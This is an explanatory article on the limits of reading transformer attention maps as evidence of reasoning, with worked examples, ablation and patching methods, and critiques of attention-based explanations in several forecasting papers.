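# Attention weights as evidence of reasoning in transformer sequence and multimodal forecasting models

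## What does an attention weight measure?

A transformer is a neural network that takes its input as a sequence of units (tokens) and repeatedly updates each one by mixing in content from others, an operation called attention. For each token, the attention weights are numbers between 0 and 1, summing to 1, that give the share of the mix coming from each token it can draw on. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Large language models now use it, and *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) describes it as the central architecture in neural forecasting too.

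Attention weights are easier to inspect than most of what happens inside a transformer because there is one for every pair of positions, they share a common scale, and they can be plotted as a heatmap. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention might have the side benefit of making models more interpretable, and noted that many attention heads in their model seemed to follow the grammar of the sentence. Forecasting researchers interpret attention in similar ways. *UniCast* (2025), which presents a forecaster for time series accompanied by images and text, treats its heatmaps as a sign that the model filters its inputs and concentrates on the content relevant to the forecast. Whether a heatmap can support that claim depends on what an attention weight measures, which follows from how it is calculated.

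### What counts as a token

For text, a token is usually a piece of a word. In Chen and Wang's illustration, "Forecasting" splits into "Fore", "cast" and "ing". Each piece has an index in a fixed vocabulary. The index itself carries no meaning, but the model uses it to look up a learned vector that does. The splits differ between models. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Anyone who draws a heatmap over whole words must therefore first decide how to merge the weights of the pieces.

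A time series has no natural unit of this kind, and model designers have tried several. Early forecasting transformers treated each observation as a token. PatchTST groups consecutive observations into one token, so 96 hourly readings in patches of 16 become 6 tokens. iTransformer turns a variable's entire history into one token. Chronos assigns each scaled value to one of a fixed set of bins and treats the bins like words.

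A vision transformer divides an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into square patches of side $p$, which gives $(H/p) \times (W/p)$ tokens, each containing all the colour channels of its patch. Weather maps resemble images, with temperature, wind and pressure in place of red, green and blue. *ClimaX* (2023), a weather and climate model, divides the map of each variable separately, so a 32 by 64 grid with patches of side 4 gives 128 tokens per variable, or 640 for five variables. *Investigating Inductive Biases for Machine Learning Emulation of Sudden Stratospheric Warmings* (2026) describes two other designs, one that stacks all variables and altitudes into the same patch and one that divides the atmosphere into three-dimensional blocks. In *HealDA* (2026), a token is a single instrument reading together with data about the observation.

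What each token represents limits what an attention map can show. If each variable is one token, the map can show how much weight inflation gets relative to interest rates, but not which month gets the weight. If each token is a patch that combines all the weather variables in a region, the map can show which region gets the weight, but can't separate wind from temperature.

### From tokens to weights

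Every token enters the network as a vector, to which the model adds information about its position (attention on its own takes no account of order). From the vector at each position $i$, three learned matrices produce three further vectors: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. Queries and keys determine the weights. Values are the content that those weights mix. For a query at position $i$ and a candidate source at position $j$,

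$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{r} \exp(q_i \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j .$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $z_i$ is the output, $d_k$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and $r$ runs over all positions that $i$ may draw on. The left-hand expression is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive shares that sum to 1. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ shrinks the scores, because dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large and would otherwise make the softmax put nearly all the weight on one key.

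The formula makes each attention weight relative. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged, so a high weight means that a key matched the query better than the other keys did, though the match may still be weak. The weights must also sum to 1, even if none of the tokens holds anything useful.

Attention weights can be compared with the coefficients of a vector autoregression, the standard linear model of several series. A vector autoregression predicts $y_t$ as $\sum_i A_i\, y_{t-i}$ plus a constant and noise, with coefficient matrices $A_i$ that stay fixed once estimated. Chen and Wang show that a single attention layer has the same form, $\sum_i a_i\, v(y_{t-i})$, except that the model recomputes the weights $a_i$ for every input window. Attention weights also differ from lag coefficients in that they are never negative and multiply a learned transformation of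 the data, while the entries of $A_i$ can be negative and multiply the data directly. Chen and Wang caution that the weights are not impulse responses, the curves economists use to trace how a shock spreads.

Many models restrict which positions can attend to which. A causal mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, so their weights become zero and each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The first position can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is 1 whatever it contains. In cross-attention, the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another, as when positions in a time series attend to the tokens of a news report. If the softmax covers only the report's tokens, their weights sum to 1 whether the report is irrelevant or informative.

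A layer runs several attention computations in parallel. These are the heads, each with its own query, key and value matrices. The original transformer had 8 heads per layer; GPT-3, the 2020 language model from OpenAI, has 96. The model joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one more learned matrix, the output projection. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that this is the same as giving each head $h$ its own slice $W_O^{(h)}$ of that matrix and adding up the results:

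$$\text{attention output at } i \;=\; \sum_h \sum_j \alpha^{(h)}_{ij}\, v^{(h)}_j\, W_O^{(h)} .$$

In this formulation, the weights $\alpha$ determine which positions a head takes information from, and an attention map shows only these weights. The value matrix and output projection separately determine what information the head moves and how that information enters the output.

In each layer, a residual connection adds the attention output to the vector already at the position, so the position keeps its earlier content however little weight it gives itself. A feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately, also with a residual connection, and normalisation steps keep the numbers in a workable range. After a few dozen such layers, the vector at any position is a running sum of everything the earlier layers added there. So from the second layer on, a weight on position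 $j$ applies to a vector that may hold a good deal of information from elsewhere in the sequence, rather than to input token $j$ itself. *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026), which works with tables and gives every column its own token, notes that attention matrices omit the value and output projections, normalisation, and the feed-forward layers.

### One head, two tokens

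Take a single head with two tokens to draw on, and let the output projection leave vectors as they are. Suppose the scores are 2.2 and 0. The softmax turns them into weights of about 0.9 and 0.1. Let token 1 have the value vector $(0.01, 0)$ and token 2 the value vector $(1, 0)$. The output is

$$0.9 \times (0.01, 0) + 0.1 \times (1, 0) = (0.009, 0) + (0.1, 0) = (0.109, 0).$$

Token 1 has nine times the attention weight of token 2, but token 2 contributes about eleven times as much to the output. A heatmap of this head's attention weights would therefore highlight the token that contributes less.

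Now suppose both tokens have the same value, $(1, 0)$. The output is then $(1, 0)$. Swapping the weights, so that token 1 has 0.1 and token 2 has 0.9, reverses the heatmap but leaves the output unchanged. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) gives the general rule that moving an amount $\delta$ of weight from token 2 to token 1 changes the output by $\delta(v_1 - v_2)$, so how much a weight matters depends on how different the values are.

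These numbers are deliberately extreme, but real models come close. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the lengths of the transformed value vectors in BERT, an early language model from Google. Earlier work had found that BERT gives very large weights to the marker that separates two passages of text, even though changing those weights barely affects the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the marker's vectors were short in the heads where its weights were large (the rank correlation was −0.69), so the product of the two was small. For ordinary words the correlation was almost zero (−0.06), and on average across heads the vector lengths typically stayed within about 22 percent of their mean. The weight is therefore not always a bad guide to a token's contribution, but it is most misleading for the tokens that stand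 out most on an attention map.

The same thing happens in vision-language models. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied image tokens that attract large weights whatever the question is. In four models, these tokens hold 29 to 77 percent of the attention within the image but supply only 3 to 16 percent of the length of the output vector. In the Gemma-4 models, however, tokens with the same high weights have value vectors of ordinary size and dominate the output of their layers, so one can't distinguish the two cases from the attention map alone.

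### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other, so a heatmap that highlights the sensible words is plausible but may not be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it to weigh a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

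People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because they would already have to understand how the model works, and then they would not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with an explanation does not establish that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the more plausible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, even though none of the highlights would reflect how the model reached its answer.

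Attention weights are a real part of the computation, but the token with the most weight may not be the one that mattered most. Whether it is became the subject of a well-known dispute around 2019. Jacovi and Goldberg treat the claim that attention is interpretable by design as one to verify like any other. They also note that any heatmap over inputs assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently, which may not be true. They would rather grade faithfulness by degree than pass or fail it, since every explanation simplifies and a counterexample to perfect faithfulness can nearly always be found.

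### Four claims about a highlighted word

Suppose a model forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand from past demand and a 20-token weather bulletin, and one cross-attention head at the forecasting position puts a weight of 0.4 on the token "heatwave". Someone who displays this might mean any of four things, each stronger than the one before:

1. The weight on "heatwave" is high.
2. The content of "heatwave" enters the representation at the forecasting position.
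3. The forecast depends on that content.
4. The dependence is a step of reasoning: the model links heat to the use of cooling and raises the forecast for that reason.

Reading off an attention weight is enough to establish that it is high, provided one names the layer, head, position and input, and gives a baseline. A weight of 0.4 is eight times the equal share of 0.05 when attention is spread over 20 tokens, but it is below the equal share of 0.5 when there are only two.

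Whether a token's content enters the representation depends on the values, as the two-token example showed. One has to multiply the weight by the transformed value vector and look at the size of the result. Direction also matters, because a vector that points against the rest of the output partly cancels it. The measure in *Contribution Weights* (2026) combines weight, length and direction. It can also be unclear what the content is, since in a deep layer the vector at "heatwave" may hold information from the whole bulletin. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to see whether they can recover a concept from a vector. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues stress in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026).

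To find out whether the forecast depends on the content, someone has to change something and watch the output. There are three common ways to do it:

- Token removal, or erasure, deletes the token from the input and reruns the model. If "heatwave" mattered, the forecast should move, and deleting a token with a low score should move it less.
- Ablation neutralises an input or an internal component, such as the output of one head. Zero ablation overwrites it with zeros. Mean ablation overwrites it with its average over a dataset, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a network.
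- Activation patching copies an internal vector from one run of the model into another. In the example from Lincroft and colleagues, a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If a vector copied from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" turns the answer into "Paris", that vector carried enough information to switch it.

Deleting "heatwave" cuts every route from the word to the forecast, while ablating one head cuts only the routes through that head. The forecast could therefore depend heavily on the word but hardly at all on the head shown in the picture. The head's output could also change without affecting the forecast because, as Chedid notes, the later layers may be insensitive to the change.

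Patching can also separate the effect of the attention weights from that of the values. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) examines how a language model assembles a word from its pieces, and traces much of the effect to a few heads in an early layer. Patching the value vectors at one position accounted for almost all of what attention contributed there, while patching the queries, the keys or the attention pattern itself changed almost nothing. In that case, the values carried the information that mattered, which an attention map would not have shown.

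A negative result can also mislead, because some models contain backup heads that take over when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup compensated for about 70 percent of the loss, so an important head looked less than a third as important as it was. The direction of patching matters too. Copying a vector from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether that vector is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. If the model raises its forecast only when the bulletin mentions heat and recent demand is already climbing, restoring either signal alone will not raise the forecast, but removing either one will lower it.

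Even solid evidence that a forecast depends on a word leaves open whether the model is reasoning. The word "heatwave" in a bulletin might change the forecast because the model links heat to cooling, or because such bulletins come out in July and the word stands in for the month. Either explanation would produce the same heatmap and pass a removal test. Telling them apart requires a stated hypothesis about the intermediate steps and experiments that could refute it, such as testing the model on a bulletin about a heatwave in January. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), evidence for a mechanism is strong when patching it in restores the behaviour, ablating it destroys the behaviour, a simpler replacement preserves the behaviour, and these results hold on examples the researchers had not used before. Joshi and colleagues add that a pathway shown to be sufficient may not be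 the only one, or even a necessary one.

Published work often leaves it unclear which claim is meant. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims, drawn from 50 papers on the internal workings of neural networks, with what each method could establish. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence. They attribute this more to unsettled vocabulary than to bad findings, since some readers take verbs such as "encodes" as causal and others take them as descriptive. "Focuses on", a common phrase for attention maps, is also ambiguous. It can mean any of the four claims about "heatwave", but an attention map establishes only that the weight is high.

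## What do researchers conclude from attention maps?

Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention in 2014, three years before the transformer, to translate English into French. In the same paper, they plotted the weights as a grid, with the English words along one side and the French words along the other. Most of the large weights lay along the diagonal, but where French puts the adjective after the noun, they followed the reversed word order.

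People who know both languages can check such a plot because they know which words correspond. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025), a systematic review of explanation methods, describes a later study that turned this check into a measurement. The study extracted word alignments from a translation model's cross-attention layers and counted the disagreements with alignments marked by human annotators. Even perfect agreement would only make the weights plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, not faithful, but the comparison can at least reveal poor alignments.

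In forecasting, nobody can annotate which inputs a model ought to use, such as which of a person's past ten years should predict their income at forty, so researchers usually ask whether the attention pattern makes sense. Three recent papers do this in different ways. *UniCast* uses an image and a text to help forecast time series. *SAGA* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Cömert, 2026) forecasts the annual earnings of people in Sweden up to thirty years ahead. *Transformer-based CoVaR* (Chen, Boot and colleagues, 2026) uses stock returns and Reuters news to estimate how badly a large American bank could do when other large banks are in trouble.

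| Paper | One token | Maps shown | Causal mask | Layers | Heads | Check on the maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *UniCast* | Image patch, word piece or stretch of the series | A few inputs | In the text models only | Early to late | Not stated | None |
| Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Cömert | One year of one person's record | Average over the test set | Yes | Not stated (the model has 6) | Apparently averaged (8 per layer) | Integrated gradients on five people |
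| Chen and colleagues | One news article plus the other banks' returns | A schematic example | No | The model has 1 | None shown | None |

### Peaks and trend words

*UniCast* connects a pretrained image encoder, text encoder and forecasting model, leaving all three unchanged and training only the connecting modules. The image and series maps come from two datasets, cash-machine withdrawals and Australian electricity demand. In BLIP, one of the two image encoders, attention covers the whole image in the early layers and concentrates on the peaks of the plotted curve in the late layers. In CLIP, the other encoder, attention starts outside the curve and moves towards it. The text maps show extra weight on phrases such as "upward trend" in examples where the forecast does rise. The series maps show weight in the middle of the history as well as at the end. The paper concludes that the model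 filters out irrelevant detail and guides the image encoders "toward task-specific reasoning".

The trouble is that the image and the text both come from the numbers the forecaster already receives. The image is a line chart of the series, and the text is a description of the trend and any seasonal pattern, which a separate AI model writes. If the numbers have been rising, the description will contain "upward trend" and the forecast will probably rise, whether or not the forecaster uses the description. Changing "upward" to "downward" while leaving the numbers and the chart alone would show whether the forecaster uses the description, but *UniCast* reports no such test.

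The paper does report forecast error with and without each kind of input. With CLIP images and no text, the mean squared error averages 0.7214 over three datasets. Adding text through the language model Qwen lowers it to 0.7213. Text helps more in other combinations. With BLIP images, it lowers the error from 0.7234 to 0.7140 with Qwen and to 0.7034 with the larger LLaMA. These figures compare separately trained models, so they don't measure how much any one forecast depends on its text. Still, a gain of 0.0001 is hard to reconcile with the idea that the text supplies important guidance about trends, at least in that combination.

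*UniCast*'s claim about guiding the image encoders lacks a baseline. BLIP's parameters never change, and *UniCast* influences it only through a learned prompt placed before the image patches. BLIP may concentrate on the peaks of any line chart. Running it on the same charts without the prompt would show how much of this focus on peaks is due to the new training.

*UniCast* also has a cross-attention step designed to measure relevance, in which patches of the series attend to the image and text tokens. The paper interprets these weights as the relevance of each kind of input, but the attention maps it shows come from the encoders and the forecasting model. Plotting the cross-attention weights would give better evidence of relevance, but would not be enough on its own, because the image and text tokens share one softmax in the published algorithm, so their weights sum to one even when neither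 input helps.

Of the four claims about "heatwave", these maps establish the first, that certain tokens received high weight on certain inputs. The conclusions about filtering and trend guidance require the third claim, that the forecast depends on those tokens, and the remark about reasoning requires the fourth.

### The first years of a career

Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Cömert had far more data to average over, with Swedish register records of 2.1 million people, of whom 141,074 formed the test set. Each token combines everything the register holds about one person in one year, including earnings, occupation, industry and family. The model receives ten years of data and forecasts the next year. It then adds a simulated version of that year to the sequence and repeats.

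For forecasts one year ahead, most of the attention goes to the last two or three years. For long horizons, it spreads over all ten years, heavily weighting the earliest observed years and years when the person changed industry or occupation. The researchers say this is consistent with the model using information about human capital (roughly, skills and experience) that the standard statistical model of earnings discards.

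"Consistent with" is careful wording, but the pattern is also consistent with other explanations. In a one-year forecast, the last observed year comes immediately before the predicted year. In a twenty-year forecast, nineteen simulated years separate them. If a year's weight were simply inversely proportional to its distance from the predicted year, the newest of the ten observed years would get ten times the weight of the oldest in a one-year forecast. In a twenty-year forecast, those same years would lie 20 to 29 years back, and the newest would get only 1.45 times the weight of the oldest. The map would flatten as the horizon grew, much as the published one does, even if the same years remained informative.

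Position bias might explain the extra weight on the earliest years, since transformers with a causal mask often put more weight on the first tokens whatever they contain. Distance alone would not explain it. The weight on years with a job change is harder to attribute to position, because it seems to depend on what happened in those years. However, people change jobs in different years, and the paper doesn't explain how it aligns those years when averaging over the test set.

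As a check, Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Cömert applied integrated gradients to predictions for five people. This attribution method moves an input in small steps from a neutral baseline to its actual value and adds up how strongly the output responds along the way. Education, industry codes and the level of past earnings scored highest for medium and long horizons, which the researchers take as confirming the attention pattern. But the reported scores rank features, so they could hardly have contradicted an attention map that ranks years. Each year's whole record is a single token, so attention can't separate education from industry, and the researchers don't report gradient results for particular years. They could have added up the gradient scores for each year and compared the resulting ranking with the attention weights.

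Two retraining experiments come closer to testing what the model depends on. Leaving out occupation and industry raised the error of the ten-year forecasts by 5.0 percent. This is fair evidence that job information helps, but not that the model uses the particular years when jobs changed. Training on five years of history instead of ten cut the model's advantage over the standard earnings model from 31.9 to 18.3 percent. The shorter history seems to drop the later years, since the paper defines the history as a person's first observed years, so this result probably isn't evidence that early years matter.

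The average map therefore shows where the attention weight goes on average, but not in which layer. The retraining results support the claim that the model depends, in a limited way, on job information and on a longer history. The human capital interpretation is a hypothesis about how the model uses the early years, and no experiment in the paper tests it.

### Channels between banks

Chen and colleagues estimate CoVaR for eight American banks between 2006 and 2013. CoVaR is the level that a bank's daily return should rarely fall below (5 percent of the time in their main results) when the other banks are in distress. Each token combines 64 numbers that summarise a news article with the returns of the seven other banks, which are the same in every token.

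In describing the model, Chen and colleagues write that attention identifies which information in returns and news most strongly influences a bank's risk and uncovers "dynamic transmission channels" through which shocks spread. The accompanying attention map is a schematic example with a few numbered news items, and their empirical results include no map from the trained model. They therefore base their conclusion only on the fact that the model computes attention weights, without showing that any particular weight is high.

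Nor could a map from this model show influence between banks, because no bank has a token of its own. Write $r$ for the seven returns and $e_j$ for the summary of article $j$. The value vector of token $j$ then has two parts, $V_r r$ from the returns and $V_e e_j$ from the article, and the output of a head at position $i$ is

$$z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,(V_r r + V_e e_j) = V_r r + \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, V_e e_j ,$$

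since the weights sum to 1. The returns pass through in full whatever the weights are. They can affect which articles get weight, because they form part of each query, but they can't receive weight themselves. (In the keys, they add the same amount to every score, which the softmax ignores.) A map could show that an article about Citigroup received a large weight. It could not show that a fall in Citigroup's shares mattered more than a fall in Wells Fargo's.

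Some evidence suggests that news affects the estimates. The version with text gives more negative figures during crises than a simpler network that uses returns alone, by as much as 0.065 in October 2008. But the two versions also differ in architecture, and over the whole test period the version with text has a lower loss for two banks, a higher loss for two, and the same loss to two decimals for the other four. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot establish whether news moves markets or markets move the news. Justifying the phrase "transmission channels" also requires an answer to that question, because the phrase, unlike the four claims about "heatwave", describes the economy and not just the model.

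One of their simulations would have made a useful baseline. They generated returns for two artificial banks and gave the model real Reuters articles that were, by construction, unrelated to those returns. The model performed well, with an average error of 0.023 against 0.039 for a network without text. Yet a heatmap would still have ranked the irrelevant articles unless the attention weights were all exactly equal.

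Unfortunately, the paper shows no real attention map, though this model's would be the easiest of the three to interpret. The model has only one layer, so each token still holds a single article when attention is computed, and the main version of the architecture has no residual connection that lets content bypass attention.

### How common the practice is

Kibria and colleagues reviewed 55 studies published between January 2020 and January 2024. All tried to explain attention-based models that combine several inputs or generate sequences. Attention-based explanations were the most common, and they often used only the final layer. Several studies averaged attention across heads. Others gave no method, including one that predicts depression from health records and one that predicts how drugs bind to proteins. Another highlighted the "top attention scores" in hospital discharge summaries without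 specifying how it calculated them.

The review also classifies how each study evaluated its explanations, whether or not these used attention:

- Qualitative judgement has 47 entries, which cover 37 different studies. Researchers compared a few explanations with intuition, with knowledge of the field or with the results of another model.
- Faithfulness has 18 entries.
- Localisation, meaning whether a highlighted region matches a marked object or word, has 5.
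- Ratings or rankings by people have 3.
- Complexity, meaning how concentrated the explanation is, has 2.
- Robustness to small changes has 1.

None of the 55 studies scrambled the model's parameters to see whether the explanation changed.

The review counts 18 studies of faithfulness, but it uses the word more loosely than Jacovi and Goldberg do. Half of the studies relied at least partly on scores such as BLEU, which count the words a generated text shares with a reference text. A high score means the output resembles what a person wrote, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The review describes only two studies in this category that masked inputs in order of their supposed importance and measured how fast accuracy fell.

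The forecasting studies in the review follow the same pattern. One used the Temporal Fusion Transformer, a forecaster with built-in importance weights, to list the inputs that matter for tourism demand in three cities. Kibria and colleagues note that the study did not comprehensively check this list against what is known about tourism. Their review may make the field look somewhat worse than it is, because it excluded studies that tested a model by ablation without also using an established explanation method.

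### What the practice has going for it

Attention maps remain popular for some good reasons. The weights are numbers the model itself used. LIME, a popular alternative, alters the input many times and fits a simpler model to the results, so its explanation is only as good as that approximation. Methods like LIME can also require a lot of computation when a model has several types of input. Attention weights need no extra runs because the model computes them for every forecast. This is why Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Cömert could average attention over their whole test set but reported integrated gradients for five people.

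Researchers can also use attention maps to find things worth testing. In the early layers of CLIP, *UniCast* found attention concentrated on parts of the picture outside the curve. The paper treats this as a stage before attention moves to the data, but researchers could also blank out those regions and see whether the forecast changes.

Attention weights can reveal some faults directly. On days with few articles, Chen and colleagues fill the empty input positions with meaningless placeholders and expect attention to ignore them. A map from the trained model would show if the placeholders were receiving half the weight. The clearest case is a faulty causal mask, which lets a forecasting model use the values it is supposed to predict. Its test accuracy may look excellent, but any weight above zero on a future value proves that the mask has failed.

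## What changes when heads are averaged or a different layer is chosen?

The earnings model of Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Cömert has 6 layers with 8 heads each, so it computes 48 sets of attention weights for every person. A published heatmap usually shows only one set, which researchers produce by averaging the heads, picking a layer, averaging the layers or selecting particular heads. The same model can look quite different depending on their choices.

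### Averaging the heads

For a layer with $H$ heads, the head average is

$$\bar\alpha_{ij} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha^{(h)}_{ij}.$$

Attention weights averaged across heads still sum to 1, so the result looks like the attention of a single head. But the average hides any differences between heads. For example, two heads average to 0.5 on a text and 0.5 on a price history if each splits its weight evenly, or if one attends only to the text and the other only to the history. The average also leaves out how each head transforms the content it attends to.

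Suppose head 1 puts 0.9 of its weight on the text and 0.1 on the history, and head 2 does the reverse. The average is 0.5 each. Now let head 1's output projection be close to zero, so that it shrinks whatever it reads to 0.01, while head 2 passes on either token at a size of 1. (Single numbers stand in for vectors here.) The contributions are

$$\text{text: } 0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.109, \qquad \text{history: } 0.1 \times 0.01 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.901.$$

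The history supplies 89 percent of the layer's output, although the averaged map shows an even split. If head 2 had the tiny projection instead, the text would supply 89 percent and the averaged map would be the same.

Heads differ in how much they contribute. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) reports that in a binary classifier, a few heads supplied most of the attention output, and ablating them lowered performance. *EEGChaT* (2025), which selects useful channels from electrodes implanted in the brain, criticizes averaging for treating all heads as equally important. It keeps a separate map for each head and matches heads across layers by number. This assumes that heads with the same number correspond, but in a standard transformer, the heads within a layer can be reordered, along with their matrices, without changing the model's output.

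### When the average is the matrix the model applies

Write $x_j$ for the vector at position $j$, and $M_h$ for head $h$'s value matrix multiplied by its slice of the output projection. If $\bar M$ is the mean of these matrices over the heads, the layer's attention output at position $i$ splits exactly into two parts:

$$\sum_h \sum_j \alpha^{(h)}_{ij}\, x_j M_h \;=\; H\sum_j \bar\alpha_{ij}\, x_j \bar M \;+\; \sum_h \sum_j \big(\alpha^{(h)}_{ij} - \bar\alpha_{ij}\big)\, x_j \big(M_h - \bar M\big).$$

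The averaged map describes the first part but not the second. The second part works like a covariance and can be large when heads that attend to different things also pass on different things. For the text in the example above, the first part is 0.505 and the second is −0.396, so the true contribution is 0.109. The second part is zero if all heads have the same attention weights, in which case averaging loses nothing, or if all heads have the same matrix $M_h$.

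The Temporal Fusion Transformer meets the latter condition by design. Lim, Arık and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting*, built it to forecast several steps ahead from a mix of fixed features, past observations and inputs known in advance, such as holidays. They argued that when every head has its own values, attention weights alone don't indicate how important a feature is. Their heads therefore have separate queries and keys but share one value matrix $W_V$, and the model averages the heads' outputs before applying a single output matrix $W_H$:

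$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_h \Big(\sum_j \alpha^{(h)}_{ij}\, x_j W_V\Big) W_H \;=\; \Big(\sum_j \bar\alpha_{ij}\, x_j\Big) W_V W_H .$$

Lim and colleagues' model uses the averaged attention matrix itself. They kept to a single attention layer for explainability, so there is no layer to choose. The averaged weights peak at daily intervals for electricity use and road traffic. For grocery sales, they have a weaker weekly pattern and favour the last few days. For stock market volatility, they are spread evenly on average.

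This design solves the problem of combining heads, but an attention weight still doesn't measure how much a time step contributes, because value vectors can differ in magnitude between time steps.

The weights are harder still to interpret because the attention layer receives the states of an LSTM rather than the raw time steps. An LSTM is a recurrent network that processes the steps in order and carries a running state forward, so the state at each hour can contain information from all the earlier hours in the window. An attention peak 24 hours back shows that the model puts weight on a summary of the series up to that hour, but not how much of that summary concerns the hour itself. *Spatially-Enhanced Temporal Fusion Transformer* (2025) points out that each state also combines all the input variables. The original model uses a separate set of weights to choose among variables before the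 LSTM.

Information can also reach the forecast without passing through attention. The LSTM runs from the past positions into the future ones, and skip connections carry its output around the attention layer, so an hour with no attention weight could still affect the forecast.

Lim and colleagues tested how much each component matters by replacing it and retraining the model. Replacing the LSTM with standard positional encoding, or the attention weights with a learned matrix that stays the same for every input, raised the error of the 90th-percentile forecasts by more than 6 percent on average, and by more than 20 percent on some datasets. The LSTM was critical for traffic, grocery sales and volatility, but the median forecasts for electricity improved without it. The daily attention peaks for electricity are therefore easier to take at face value than the similar peaks for traffic. Because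 a fixed matrix still brings in information from the past, the attention test shows only that adjusting the weights to each input helps.

By default, PyTorch Forecasting's *Source code for pytorch_forecasting.models.temporal_fusion_transformer._tft* plots the head-averaged weights for only the first forecast step. In an hourly forecast of the next 24 hours, the default plot shows how much weight each past hour gets in the forecast for the first hour. The pattern for the last hour may look different.

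### What a position holds in a deep layer

Most transformers stack several attention layers, and each one further mixes information from different positions, much as the LSTM does before attention in the Temporal Fusion Transformer. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) measured this mixing in a 12-layer version of BERT. It calculated how sensitive each position's vector was to small changes in every input token, then converted each position's sensitivities into shares that sum to 100 percent. The position's own token had a median share of 30.6 percent after the first layer, 14.4 percent after the sixth and 10.7 percent after the last.

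The passages averaged 58 tokens, so an equal share would be only 1.7 percent, and a position's own token usually remained the largest single contributor. In the last two layers, however, some other token contributed more at 30 percent of positions. Brunner and colleagues therefore question the habit of adding up the attention to a position across layers, since the position may hold a different mixture in each. (They also prove that, for long inputs, different attention weights can produce the same output.)

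Their results partly support the usual way of reading attention maps. A simple linear transformation of the last layer's vectors identified the original token at 93 percent of positions, although it only had to choose among the tokens in the same passage. A position can evidently keep a recognisable trace of its own word while most of its content comes from elsewhere. The label on a heatmap's axis therefore usually identifies the token a vector started from, but gives little information about what else the vector contains.

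In models with a causal mask, each position can take in content only from itself and earlier positions. In the earnings model, weight on the first year is therefore weight on that year's record alone, at any layer, whereas weight on the tenth year may bring in content from all ten. So, at least in maps from a later layer, the concentration on the last two or three years in short forecasts does not show that the model neglects the earlier ones.

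### First layer, last layer or all of them

The first layer has the advantage that every position still holds only its own token. This made a large difference in one small model. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the missing verb in a sentence should be singular or plural (singular after "the key to the cabinets", for example). They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word marker, measured how much the probability of the right answer changed, and compared the results with the head-averaged attention from the position that feeds the prediction. They also compared that attention with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in each word.

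| Layer | Rank correlation with effect of replacing words | Rank correlation with gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 3 | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

In this model, an attention map from the first layer would be a fair guide to the words that matter, but one from the third or fourth would be useless. The correlations also varied widely between sentences, with standard deviations of 0.27 to 0.52 for the replacement test.

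The first layer is not a safe choice in general, though. When Abnar and Zuidema tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained to classify sentence sentiment, the correlation with gradients was 0.12 in the first layer and 0.09 in the last. First-layer maps are also suspect as evidence of what a model does with a particular input, because the position that feeds the prediction starts as a standard marker. Its query in the first layer can't yet reflect anything in the sentence, so its weights can reflect only a general preference for certain words and positions.

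Many of the studies that Kibria and colleagues reviewed used attention weights from only the last layer. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) notes that this ignores how information travelled through the earlier layers. Suppose a middle layer copies the content of "heatwave" into the full stop at the end of a weather bulletin, and the last layer picks it up there. A last-layer map would highlight the full stop. Attention rollout is meant to correct for this by multiplying the layers' attention matrices together.

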